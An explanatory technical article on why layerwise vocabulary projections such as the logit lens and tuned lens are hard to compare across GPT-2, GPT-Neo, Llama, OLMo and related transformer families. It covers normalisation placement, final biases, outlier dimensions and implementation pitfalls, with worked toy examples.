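# Why layerwise vocabulary projections are hard to compare across transformer architectures such as GPT, Llama and OLMo

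## How an intermediate layer is read as a prediction

A layerwise vocabulary projection inspects a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, partway through its computation. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and normally predicts the next word only after the last one. The projection takes the vector from an earlier layer, feeds it directly into the model's own output stage, and records the resulting next-word prediction. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve, such as the probability of "Paris" from the first layer to the last.

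Such curves are easy to draw for a single model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) plots them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. On prompts where the model strongly favours one answer, the probability of that answer stayed near zero up to layer 21 and climbed above 0.9 over the last six layers. Comparing this curve with one from GPT-2, Llama or OLMo does not by itself show which model arrives at the answer sooner, because the height of each curve also depends on how the network normalises its vectors and the form of input its output stage requires, which differ between model families.

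### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version first uses an embedding matrix to convert each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the blog post that introduced the projection method as the "logit lens", describes this step. The vector then changes from layer to layer, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state for that token's position.

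A transformer layer usually contains one attention block and one MLP (or feed-forward) block. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, while the MLP block transforms each position on its own. Each block computes a vector and adds it to the hidden state. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write a layer's output as the old hidden state plus the attention output plus the MLP output. The hidden state at any point in the network is therefore the token's embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

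At the top, the model multiplies the last hidden state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The predicted probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, but multiplying every logit by 5 widens the gaps and shifts probability toward the top token. Without a correction for length, a longer hidden state pointing in the same direction would therefore give a more confident prediction.

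Normalisation is that correction. Two versions are common:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d components of x, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The model learns the gain vector g and the bias vector b in training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm succeeds because it rescales x, not because it subtracts the mean. They found that RMSNorm gave comparable quality with 7 to 64 per cent less running time. Multiplying x by a positive constant doesn't change the output of either function. Adding the same constant to every component changes the output of RMSNorm but not that of LayerNorm.

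RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √d before applying the gain. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that the normalised states therefore lie on a sphere, and the logits lie on an ellipse determined by W_U and the gain. Training thus fits W_U to vectors from one particular surface, and a raw hidden state from the middle of the network will generally not lie on that surface.

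### Where the normalisation sits

Write h for the hidden state and F for a block. The models in question use three placements:

Post-norm: h ← Norm(h + F(h))

Pre-norm: h ← h + F(Norm(h))

Reordered norm: h ← h + Norm(F(h))

The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm, which normalises the residual stream itself after every addition to it. Pre-norm normalises only the copy of the hidden state that each block takes as input. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains that a pre-norm model needs one extra normalisation between the last layer and the prediction, because the stream itself has not been normalised before that point. This final normalisation has its own gain, separate from those inside the layers. GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models are both pre-norm, but GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and Llama uses RMSNorm.

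The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 uses reordered norm. It applies RMSNorm to the outputs of attention and the MLP just before adding them to the residual stream, as described in its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025). (The report's second equation gives the MLP the layer's original input instead of the state that attention has just updated, which is probably a misprint.) A block can also normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h))), as Google's Gemma 2 does. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named this arrangement in *Peri-LN*.

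### The logit lens

In a pre-norm model the residual stream is a plain sum, and this gives the logit lens an exact meaning. Let h_ℓ be the hidden state after layer ℓ, and let u_k be everything that layer k adds. With L layers, the model's real output is

softmax(Norm_final(h_ℓ + u_{ℓ+1} + … + u_L) W_U)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from this expression by setting all the later updates to zero:

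lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(Norm_final(h_ℓ) W_U)

The reading at layer 10 is the prediction the model would make if every layer above the tenth added nothing. For a pre-norm model, this is exact. It is less clear that zero is a sensible substitute for the later layers' updates. Belrose and colleagues point out that these updates may be far from zero on average, in which case the output stage receives a vector unlike any it normally receives.

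Reordered norm preserves the plain sum, so the same identity holds, although normalising each update changes how much it can contribute. Post-norm breaks the identity because the normalisation after a later block still acts on the stream even when that block adds nothing. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapted the lens to Leela, a post-norm chess network, by zeroing the later block outputs and leaving the later normalisations in place.

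GPT-2's intermediate vectors often make sense as predictions, and nostalgebraist thought that this needed explaining. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate the vector it receives in some arbitrary way and work in the rotated coordinates. Its final predictions would be identical, but multiplying a middle layer's state by W_U would give nonsense. Such a model is unlikely because residual connections make it easy for a layer to pass its input on unchanged, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. The strength of both tendencies can vary from model to model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists shared coordinates as the main assumption behind vocabulary projection.

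### Two models with one output

Readings can differ without any rotation. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, hidden states with two components, and RMSNorm without a gain. If its unembedding is the identity matrix, the two components of the normalised state are the two logits.

Models P and Q have two layers each. Both start at (1, 1) and end at (3, 1). P adds (1, 0) twice, passing through (2, 1). Q adds (0, 1), reaching (1, 2), and then adds (2, −1).

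Both models end in the state (3, 1), which has a root mean square of √5, about 2.24. Dividing by it gives logits of 1.34 and 0.45, and softmax turns the gap of 0.89 into a probability of 0.71 for token A. Midway, the state is (2, 1) in P and (1, 2) in Q, both with a root mean square of about 1.58. After division, A's logit is 0.63 higher than the other token's in P and 0.63 lower in Q, so the logit lens gives A a probability of 0.65 in P and 0.35 in Q.

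The final output does not determine the intermediate reading. P and Q make the same predictions on this input, yet a layerwise plot shows A ahead throughout in P and B ahead at the midpoint in Q. Neither reading is an error, since Q would give B a probability of 0.65 if its last update were removed. Q's first layer may have computed evidence for B, or it may be using that component as temporary storage, which the second layer reads and clears. The curve is the same in both cases. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes layerwise readings as an "evolution of belief", which for Q fits only the first case.

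### What a comparison would need

Comparing two models by the predictions read from their intermediate layers requires the same procedure for both, a measure of depth that means the same thing in both, and a readout that suits both equally well.

Matching layers by relative depth lines up the first and last layers of two models, but it assumes that the middle layers correspond. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers five models with between 28 and 48 layers, calls direct layer-by-layer comparison "not meaningful", and rescales every layer number to a relative depth between 0 and 1. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) similarly averages its results over fifths of the layers, so that the first 20 per cent of layers in one model are grouped with the first 20 per cent in another. P and Q, however, disagree even though both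 are at relative depth 0.5.

Even a layer number is ambiguous, because researchers can take a reading at several points within a layer. *TriLens* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, projects three vectors per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models miscount letters, reads the residual stream just before attention and again just before the MLP. "Layer 10" in one study can therefore be half a layer away from "layer 10" in another, which matters if a prediction forms within a few layers, as it did in the Qwen model Rana studied.

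It is harder to guarantee that the readout suits both models, because training fits W_U only to final hidden states. If the probability of the right answer is low at layer 10, either the model has not yet computed the answer, or it encodes the answer in directions that W_U does not pick up. If one model's middle layers are better aligned with its output stage than another's, that model will appear to compute the answer earlier even if it does not.

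Vector size can cause a similar confusion. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks how far hidden states in Llama, Mistral and OLMo 2 models point along a direction associated with harmful requests. Without normalisation, the projection also depended on the size of the hidden state, which varied between layers, prompt lengths and model families. Scaling both vectors to unit length improved detection by a modest 1.3 to 1.8 points of F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. The paper projects onto a single direction rather than a vocabulary, but the size of the hidden state can vary just as much when it is projected onto W_U, and the exponential in the softmax then magnifies the effect.

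### Three recipes under one name

Papers differ on whether the logit lens includes normalisation, even though much depends on it. Rai and colleagues leave normalisation out of their description of the transformer for brevity but include LayerNorm in their formula for the lens. Zhang and colleagues leave it out of both. Their survey, like the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) and the study *LLM Microscope* (2025), defines the lens as the hidden state times the unembedding matrix. Some of these formulas may be shorthand for code that does normalise, but a reader who implements them as written will get a lens without normalisation.

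Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, use the short formula to compare models. They project hidden states from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, and from two Llama-based models, add up the probabilities of a word's translations in 13 languages, and apply a threshold of 0.1. They report that Aya-23 activates more languages in its later layers than Llama 3.1 does. The paper states that it takes the residual stream before layer normalisation and credits this choice to nostalgebraist, whose *interpreting GPT* says that its plots use block outputs after layer norm, before the learned gain and bias. If the calculation followed the printed formula, the length of each model's hidden states affected how peaked its probabilities were, and so how many languages cleared the threshold. The finding may well hold after normalisation, but the printed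 formula does not rule out a difference in scale as the cause.

Most papers that specify which normalisation they apply use the final one. *TriLens* is unusually explicit, giving separate symbols to the normalisation inside each layer and the final normalisation, and using only the final one in the lens. Datta and colleagues instead pass each hidden state through the "corresponding" LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which, read literally, is the next block's. Its gain is trained to scale that block's input and has no particular connection with W_U. The choice matters only because the learned parameters differ. Without gains, every RMSNorm in a model is the same function, apart from the small constant that prevents division by zero.

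The toy models show how much the recipes can differ. Suppose the second layer normalises its input with a gain of (1, 2), while the final normalisation still has none.

| Hidden state | Final normalisation | No normalisation | Layer's own normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P midway, (2, 1) | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Q midway, (1, 2) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Both at the end, (3, 1) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

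Each entry is the probability of token A. In the last row, the layer's-own recipe uses the final normalisation because no block follows. The gap between the readings with and without the final normalisation grows with the scale of the state. If P's midway state were (20, 10) instead of (2, 1), the reading with the final normalisation would still be 0.65, but the reading without it would exceed 0.99.

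Recipes also differ in which tokens they count after the softmax. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), on language models that judge whether news is fake, reports the probability of the top token in the whole vocabulary and, separately, the probability of the answer letters A and B rescaled to sum to one. In the middle layers the top token is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter, so the two probabilities can measure quite different things there. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and "no" for Llama and Qwen, and for Qwen it also includes the Chinese equivalents. This is reasonable for a bilingual model, but it means that the plotted quantity is not quite the same in the two models.

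### Checking the last layer

Comparing the lens with the model's real output at the last layer catches many mistakes. No later updates remain to set to zero there, so the two must match when the final normalisation is applied exactly once. Rana checked this for every prompt. In the table, the unnormalised recipe fails this test, giving 0.88 where the model's output is 0.71.

The final normalisation should be applied only once, but software does not always make clear whether a state it returns has already been normalised. In *Last layer hidden state*, a thread on the forum of Hugging Face, whose library distributes most open models, a user had obtained 13 hidden states from the 12-layer GPT-2, one for the embedding and one per layer. The user could not tell whether the last state came from before or after the final normalisation. If it came from after, a lens that normalises every state will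 normalise that one twice. A second pass is harmless if RMSNorm has no gain, but a gain would be applied twice. If the toy models have a final gain of (2, 1), the correct probability for A at the end is 0.90, while normalising twice gives 0.93, an error that is easy to overlook on a plot.

Differences between models' code can also cause errors. Dumas (2025) describes *nnterp*, a library that gives more than 50 model variants a common interface and a built-in logit lens, and notes that GPT-2 and Llama use different names for their layers. An update to the Hugging Face library also changed what Qwen and Llama layers return, from a tuple (a list of several results) to a single array of numbers. Older code that took the first element of the tuple would still run, but when several texts were processed together, it would return the numbers for only the first text. Dumas reports that the change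 caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Comparing each model's last-layer reading with its real output, on more than one text at a time, would expose this kind of bug.

Passing the test guarantees little about the earlier layers. The layer's-own recipe passes because it differs from the standard one only at layers that have no real output to compare with. P and Q also pass, both with 0.71 at the final layer, but their midway readings are 0.65 and 0.35.

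## GPT-2: the model on which direct projection works

The logit lens was first used on GPT-2, which is still one of the models it suits best. A 2026 trial found that the logit lens did better than the newer Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small. The trial tracked the token that the model ultimately ranked first. Over 60 test prompts, the logit lens gave that token a median rank between 1 and 43, out of 50,257 tokens, at all 11 layers tested. The same method gives mostly unusable readings on GPT-Neo, an open model with a similar design.

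GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The smallest has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and the largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), which trains new networks to GPT-2 small's specification, lists pre-norm with LayerNorm and tied embeddings. Tied embeddings means that one matrix both converts tokens into vectors at the input and scores them at the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write the output stage as

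p = softmax(LN_final(h_L) W_U)

Here h_L is the hidden state after the last layer, LN_final is the final LayerNorm, and W_U is the transpose of the embedding matrix. Because of this tying, multiplying a token's embedding by W_U puts nearly all the probability on that same token, so even the vector that enters the first layer has a readable projection. The lens therefore has a known start, the token just read, and a known end, the prediction of the next token.

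### The 2020 experiment

The experiment in *interpreting GPT* used GPT-2 XL and part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At each position in the text, nostalgebraist projected the vector leaving each of the 48 layers. Because these readings leave out the final LayerNorm's gain and bias, the last one only approximates GPT-2's real output. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which compares GPT-2 with a smaller model trained to imitate it, applies the complete final LayerNorm. (The paper calls its method a "tuned" logit lens, but the formula contains no trained correction.)

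In the earliest layers, the top guesses were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right type. Sensible guesses appeared well before the last layer, such as "enormous" and "massive" after "GPT-3, an". After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers produced the correct "oregressive". Later guesses were not always better. After "model with 175", an early guess of "million" was replaced by a comma, but the next word in the text is "billion".

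A plot of top guesses hides everything below first place, so nostalgebraist also traced the rank, at every layer, of the token that the last layer would put first. By the middle of the network this token was usually among the leading candidates, although their order was not yet settled. The post also compares each layer's whole distribution q with the final distribution p by their KL divergence:

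KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i)

This is zero if the two distributions agree. It dropped sharply across the first layer and then declined smoothly over the rest.

Some predictions appeared much later. In one test, the text contained "when people say plasma" and later began the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. In a text that repeated itself exactly, the pattern appeared only in the upper half of the network. A low ranking in an earlier layer may mean that the model had not yet retrieved the word, or that projecting through W_U did not reveal it.

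### Why the input token vanishes

nostalgebraist had expected a gradual handover, with early layers resembling the input and late layers resembling the output. Instead, the input token dropped out of the top guesses almost at once. The choice of measure exaggerated the jump. KL(p ‖ q) becomes very large if q gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under p, and the bare embedding's reading does this to nearly every token except the input. If the final output gives "billion" a probability of 0.9 and the embedding's reading gives it e^−40, that one token contributes about 36 nats.

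The commenters Gurkenglas and algon33 suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead, and nostalgebraist added the new plots to the post. The first layer still produced a jump, but a much smaller one. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257, and the first "plasma" in the test text stayed especially high.

Another reason for the first layer to move away from the embedding is that a tied embedding, left unchanged, predicts that every word will follow itself, which is rarely right. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, ran 3,000 web documents through the model and subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP block. The average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers evidently did not need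 the original embedding, because the first MLP had already written the token's identity to the stream in another form. If the XL model works the same way, the input token disappears from the readings while the later layers can still use it.

### Testing the rotation argument

The rotated model that nostalgebraist imagined would make the same predictions as GPT-2, but its intermediate readings would be meaningless. Later work on compressing and training transformers explains more exactly why residual connections discourage such a rotation.

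Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate an entire RMSNorm transformer without changing its output. The same rotation matrix Q has to act on the embeddings, on every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and on W_U. The proof relies on the fact that rotation leaves a vector's length alone, so normalising and rotating can happen in either order. A LayerNorm model such as GPT-2 qualifies after a rewriting step that moves the mean subtraction and the gains into neighbouring matrices. This shared rotation does not harm the lens, because W_U turns along with the hidden state:

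RMSNorm(hQ) QᵀW_U = RMSNorm(h) QQᵀW_U = RMSNorm(h) W_U

Each GPT-2 layer adds its update to the old hidden state, so the two vectors must use the same coordinates. A rotation that differed from layer to layer would break the lens. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that rotating a model leaves its computation exactly the same only if the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix share one rotation. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), using different rotations in successive layers requires an extra matrix on the residual path, "a new operation". GPT-2 has no such matrix, so a model with these rotations would differ from GPT-2 in more than its weights.

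The blocks could still approximate the effect of the missing matrix. To turn h into hQ, a block would have to add hQ − h, which cancels the old vector and supplies the new one. It cannot do this exactly for every h, because pre-norm gives the block the same input for h and 2h, even though they need updates of different sizes. The first layer of GPT-2 appears to do something similar when it replaces the token's embedding with another encoding, so residual connections make a change of coordinates harder but do not rule it out.

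Weight decay gives weaker support. In two dimensions, turning (1, 0) by 90 degrees in one step means adding (−1, 1), which has a squared length of 2. Spreading the turn evenly over 48 layers takes 48 small additions, whose squared lengths sum to only about 0.05. If larger updates need larger weights, weight decay favours the gradual turn over the sudden one, but a model could still drift by a right angle between its first and last layers while each layer stayed closely aligned with the next. Together, the two tendencies make it likely that readings change smoothly and that the late ones make sense, but they don't determine how early the readings become sensible. Residual connections also don't distinguish GPT-2 from GPT-Neo, which has them too.

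### The final bias and common words

The complete final LayerNorm includes a bias, b, and multiplying out the logit lens shows what it does:

logits(h) = (g ⊙ (h − μ)/σ) W_U + b W_U

The second term does not contain h, so it is a fixed list of 50,257 numbers, one per token, which the lens adds at every layer and for every text. Adding c to a token's logit multiplies its probability by exp(c), before the softmax rescales the total to one. The list therefore works like a set of prior odds, which the hidden state then adjusts.

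These odds mostly follow how common each token is. In GPT-2 small, the highest values belong to words such as "the" and "and", and the lowest to very rare tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" (McCormick, 2025, *Patterns and Messages*). The 2026 trial on GPT-2 small found a correlation of 0.656 between the list and the logarithm of token frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues earlier reported a rank correlation of 0.78 with frequency in the training corpus.

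Kobayashi and colleagues also removed the bias from all four sizes of GPT-2. They ran 5,000 text sequences through each model, averaged its predictions over all positions, and measured how far this average was from the corpus word frequencies.

| GPT-2 size | Rank correlation of the list with frequency | KL divergence from corpus frequencies, with bias | Same, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
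| Medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the bias, GPT-2 small gave common words much less probability and rare words much more. GPT-2 XL hardly changed, although its list of numbers follows word frequency almost as closely as GPT-2 small's does. Rank correlation measures only the order of the numbers, and their spread in XL is probably too small to have much effect. Leaving out the bias therefore probably didn't change nostalgebraist's XL plots much, though leaving out the gain may have.

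In GPT-2 small, the bias strongly affects the lens's readings. When the 2026 trial subtracted it, the median rank of the model's own top token at layer 0, the first layer, worsened from 43 to 910. Much of what looked like a good early guess was a general preference for common words. Rank 910 is still within the top 2 per cent of the vocabulary, so the rest of the reading carries some information about the outcome. The drop may overstate the effect if the target remained the top token of the unaltered model, because the bias would then have helped to choose the target but no longer contributed to the reading.

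The same trial gives a median rank of 220 at layer 0 of GPT-2 medium, with the bias in place. On a plot, GPT-2 small would seem closer to its answer after one layer than GPT-2 medium. The weaker bias in GPT-2 medium is one possible reason. Further training can also change the list. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the list's correlation with word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

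Some software makes it easy to lose the bias. The experiments in *Copy Suppression* used a library that rewrites GPT-2's weights so that LayerNorm only rescales its input, while the output probabilities stay the same. This moves the final gain and bias into the output step. A researcher who multiplies by the rewritten matrix but forgets its offset drops the frequency term, a mistake the last-layer check would reveal.

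### Early ranks in a model without a bias

Llama's final RMSNorm has no bias, so its logits have no b W_U term. Any preference for common words has to come through the hidden state, the gain and W_U. A toy example shows how this affects the curves. Suppose token A is common, token B is rare, and the text gives no hint about which comes next. Models R and S both use RMSNorm without a gain and have the identity matrix as W_U. Both give A a final probability of 0.73 only because it is common.

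R has a final bias of (1, 0). Its hidden state can stay at (1, 1), in which case the lens gives A a probability of 0.73 at every layer. S has no bias. Its hidden state also starts at (1, 1), where the lens gives A a probability of 0.50. Its last layer adds (0.366, −0.634), which moves the state to (1.366, 0.366) and raises the probability to 0.73. R's prediction therefore seems to be settled from the start and S's only at the end, although neither model has used any information from the text.

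For the same reason, the first layers of GPT-2 small and a Llama model could have equally informative hidden states even if the rank is 43 in GPT-2 small and much worse in the Llama model. Their different vocabulary sizes make the ranks even harder to compare.

Common words can also dominate early readings for other reasons. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) grouped each layer's top-ranked tokens by how often they occur in a corpus, and found that the ten most frequent tokens dominated the early layers. The paper used the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. The correction includes an offset fitted to the model's final predictions, so it may itself produce common words when the hidden state contains little usable information.

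Removing the bias from GPT-2 does not make its readings neutral either. *Copy Suppression* notes that function words, such as "of" and "the", tend to have shorter vectors than average in GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix. A shorter vector limits how much a hidden state can raise a word's score, so these words may depend more on the bias to rank first. Without the bias, the reading also no longer matches what GPT-2 would predict if its remaining layers added nothing. Someone comparing GPT-2 with Llama could report ranks both with and without the bias to show how much of an early-layer difference depends on it.

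## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT: direct projection fails and a correction is learned

In May 2021, nostalgebraist updated *interpreting GPT* with a notebook that tried the logit lens on more models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Some were GPT-Neo models, an open imitation of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI. Like GPT-2, GPT-Neo is a pre-norm model with LayerNorm and tied embeddings. Unlike GPT-2, it alternates by default between layers that attend to all the earlier text and layers that attend to a window of 256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation. This difference doesn't directly affect the final normalisation or the unembedding matrix.

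The lens still failed on GPT-Neo. In the smaller models, the top tokens were extremely improbable at every layer before the last. In the larger ones, only some layers produced tokens that made partial sense.

### Keeping the last layer

nostalgebraist's remedy was to run the last layer as usual and skip only the layers in between:

lens_ext(h_ℓ) = softmax(LN_final(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ)) W_U)

Here F_L(h) is everything the last layer adds to the state h. If GPT-Neo's last layer converts the residual stream into the form W_U requires, keeping that layer should make earlier states readable.

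Keeping the last layer helped only in part. Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Even with the last layer kept, they found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. One likely reason is that the last layer normally receives the output of layer 31. A state from layer 10 may differ so much from that output that the last layer can't produce a meaningful output from it.

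The remedy of keeping the last layer also changes the measurement. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer for GPT-Neo, left it out for GPT-2, OPT and two other families, and tested BLOOM both ways. The reading at layer 10 therefore leaves out only layers 11 to 31 for GPT-Neo but every later layer for GPT-2. This means the paper's curves for these two models are not directly comparable.

### A constant vector in the embeddings

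In a forum discussion, Arora found that the token embeddings of the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo nearly all point in the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Another commenter traced this to a large vector that all the embeddings share. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has a length of 11. Subtracting the mean brought the average similarity close to zero.

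A short calculation shows what such a vector does to a projection. Write each embedding as e_i = m + d_i, where m is the shared part and d_i is particular to token i. With tied embeddings and no normalisation, the bare embedding of token j gives token i the score

e_j · e_i = (m · m + d_j · m) + m · d_i + d_j · d_i

The bracket is the same for every i, so the softmax ignores it. The last term is usually largest when i = j, which is why projecting GPT-2's bare embeddings returns the input token. The middle term doesn't depend on the input. In GPT-Neo, d_i has a length of about 3, so d_j · d_j is about 9, while m · d_i can reach 33. The middle term can therefore determine the ranking, so that the same token comes first whatever the text. Arora observed that the projection's top token was always the one with the longest embedding.

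This result shows how a constant vector in the residual stream can fill the readings with tokens unrelated to the text. It covers only the embeddings of the smallest model, without LayerNorm, so it does not explain why layer 20 of the largest model is unreadable.

### BLOOM and OPT: the input token stays on top

BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT, a family of models from Meta, both appeared in 2022. Belrose and colleagues found a different failure on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. For example, given "The capital of France is", the lens would keep returning "is".

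In GPT-2, the input token drops out of the top guesses after the first layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the input embedding apparently remains the strongest visible part of the residual stream for much longer. Later blocks may already have added evidence for the answer that a plot of top tokens would not show. A reader comparing such a plot with GPT-2's could then conclude that BLOOM starts predicting late, when the models may instead differ in how soon they erase the input.

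### Errors in a predictable direction

The lens can also be wrong on average. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the final output over all positions in a dataset, which gives each token v an average probability p̄(v). They did the same with the lens at layer ℓ to get q̄_ℓ(v), and defined the bias of the lens as KL(p̄ ‖ q̄_ℓ). (This has nothing to do with the bias vector inside LayerNorm.)

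For GPT-Neo-2.7B, again with the last layer kept, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically underestimates the probabilities of tokens the model's output makes likely by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model has about 75 times as many parameters.

This test is lenient because a lens could match the model's average prediction and still be wrong at every position, for example by predicting "cat" wherever the model predicts "dog" and the reverse. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between two averages cannot exceed the average divergence at individual positions. The average error per position in GPT-Neo was therefore also at least 4 to 5 bits.

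Belrose and colleagues argue against treating the sequence of readings as beliefs being updated on evidence. A rational reasoner's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict, because the reasoner should already have made the change. If the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.1 per cent at some layer and the final output gives it 4 per cent, anyone who knew this could profit by betting against the lens. This does not show that the hidden states lack information, since a fixed correction can remove a predictable error.

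### Why a middle state does not fit the output stage

One cause is that the logit lens sets the later updates to zero, but these updates may have a non-zero average that the model relies on as a constant. For example, a toy model could have the same tokens, normalisation and W_U as P and Q, and a last layer that adds (−3, 0) whatever the text.

| Text | State before the last layer | Lens: probability of A | Final state | Output: probability of A |
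|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 0.65 | (1, 2) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 0.80 | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

The lens ranks A first for both texts, although the state before the last layer already determines that the model will output B for text 1. Adding (−3, 0) to the state before projecting it gives the right answer for both texts.

Outlier dimensions are another cause. Hidden states often contain a few components that are far larger or more variable than the rest, and these outliers differ across layers. Pythia 12B has 5,120 components, and two outliers emerge at layer 4. Suppose that 5,119 components have a size of about 1 and one has a size of 500. The root mean square is then about 7 instead of 1, so normalisation makes every ordinary component about seven times smaller than it would be without the outlier. The gaps between logits that depend on those components shrink equally. If a later layer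 removes the large component, the model's output is unaffected, but the earlier readings are distorted.

A component that grows only near the end causes the opposite problem. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layers of eight models on 50,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. It found between 4 and 38 dimensions per model whose median size was among the top 1 per cent of all values in the layer. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. In Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B, OLMo2-13B and Qwen-14B, they push predictions towards common words by a nearly constant amount. For example, when Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outliers still strongly favour "the", but the other dimensions outweigh them.

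A logit lens applied before these dimensions grow probably misses their push towards common words and gives those words too little probability. GPT-2's final bias, which the lens adds at every layer, would supply a similar push from the start. The remaining three models differ. Setting the outliers to zero lowered Pythia-12B's accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, but lowered OPT-13B's and Gemma-9B's by less than half a point each. StableLM-12B's accuracy fell by 19 points, yet its outliers did not consistently favour any particular word. A correction designed around one model's outliers would therefore not suit all the others.

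Belrose and colleagues also found a more gradual change. The covariance matrix of a layer's hidden states records how much each dimension varies across texts and which dimensions vary together. They compared the matrices A and B of two layers by

similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. In Pythia 12B, the two outliers at first dominated the result. With these removed, similarity fell smoothly as layers grew further apart, an effect the paper calls representational drift. The last layer often differed sharply from those before it, and W_U is trained on the last layer's states.

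### From a bias to the tuned lens

The toy model's error disappears with one added vector, so Belrose and colleagues first give the lens a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

softmax(LN_final(h_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U)

If b_ℓ equals the average of everything the later layers add, the lens replaces the missing updates with their mean instead of with zero.

A vector cannot correct a change of coordinates. Suppose another toy model has the states (2, 1) and (1, 2) for two equally common texts, and its last layer swaps the components. The updates are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to zero, so the best b_ℓ changes nothing and the lens is wrong both times. A matrix that swaps the components corrects both readings. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned matrix A_ℓ:

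tuned_ℓ(h_ℓ) = softmax(LN_final(h_ℓ A_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U)

The final normalisation and W_U stay as they are. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average of

KL(p ‖ tuned_ℓ(h_ℓ))

where p is the model's own final distribution for the same position. Using p instead of the true next token removes the incentive for the map to learn more about text than the model knows.

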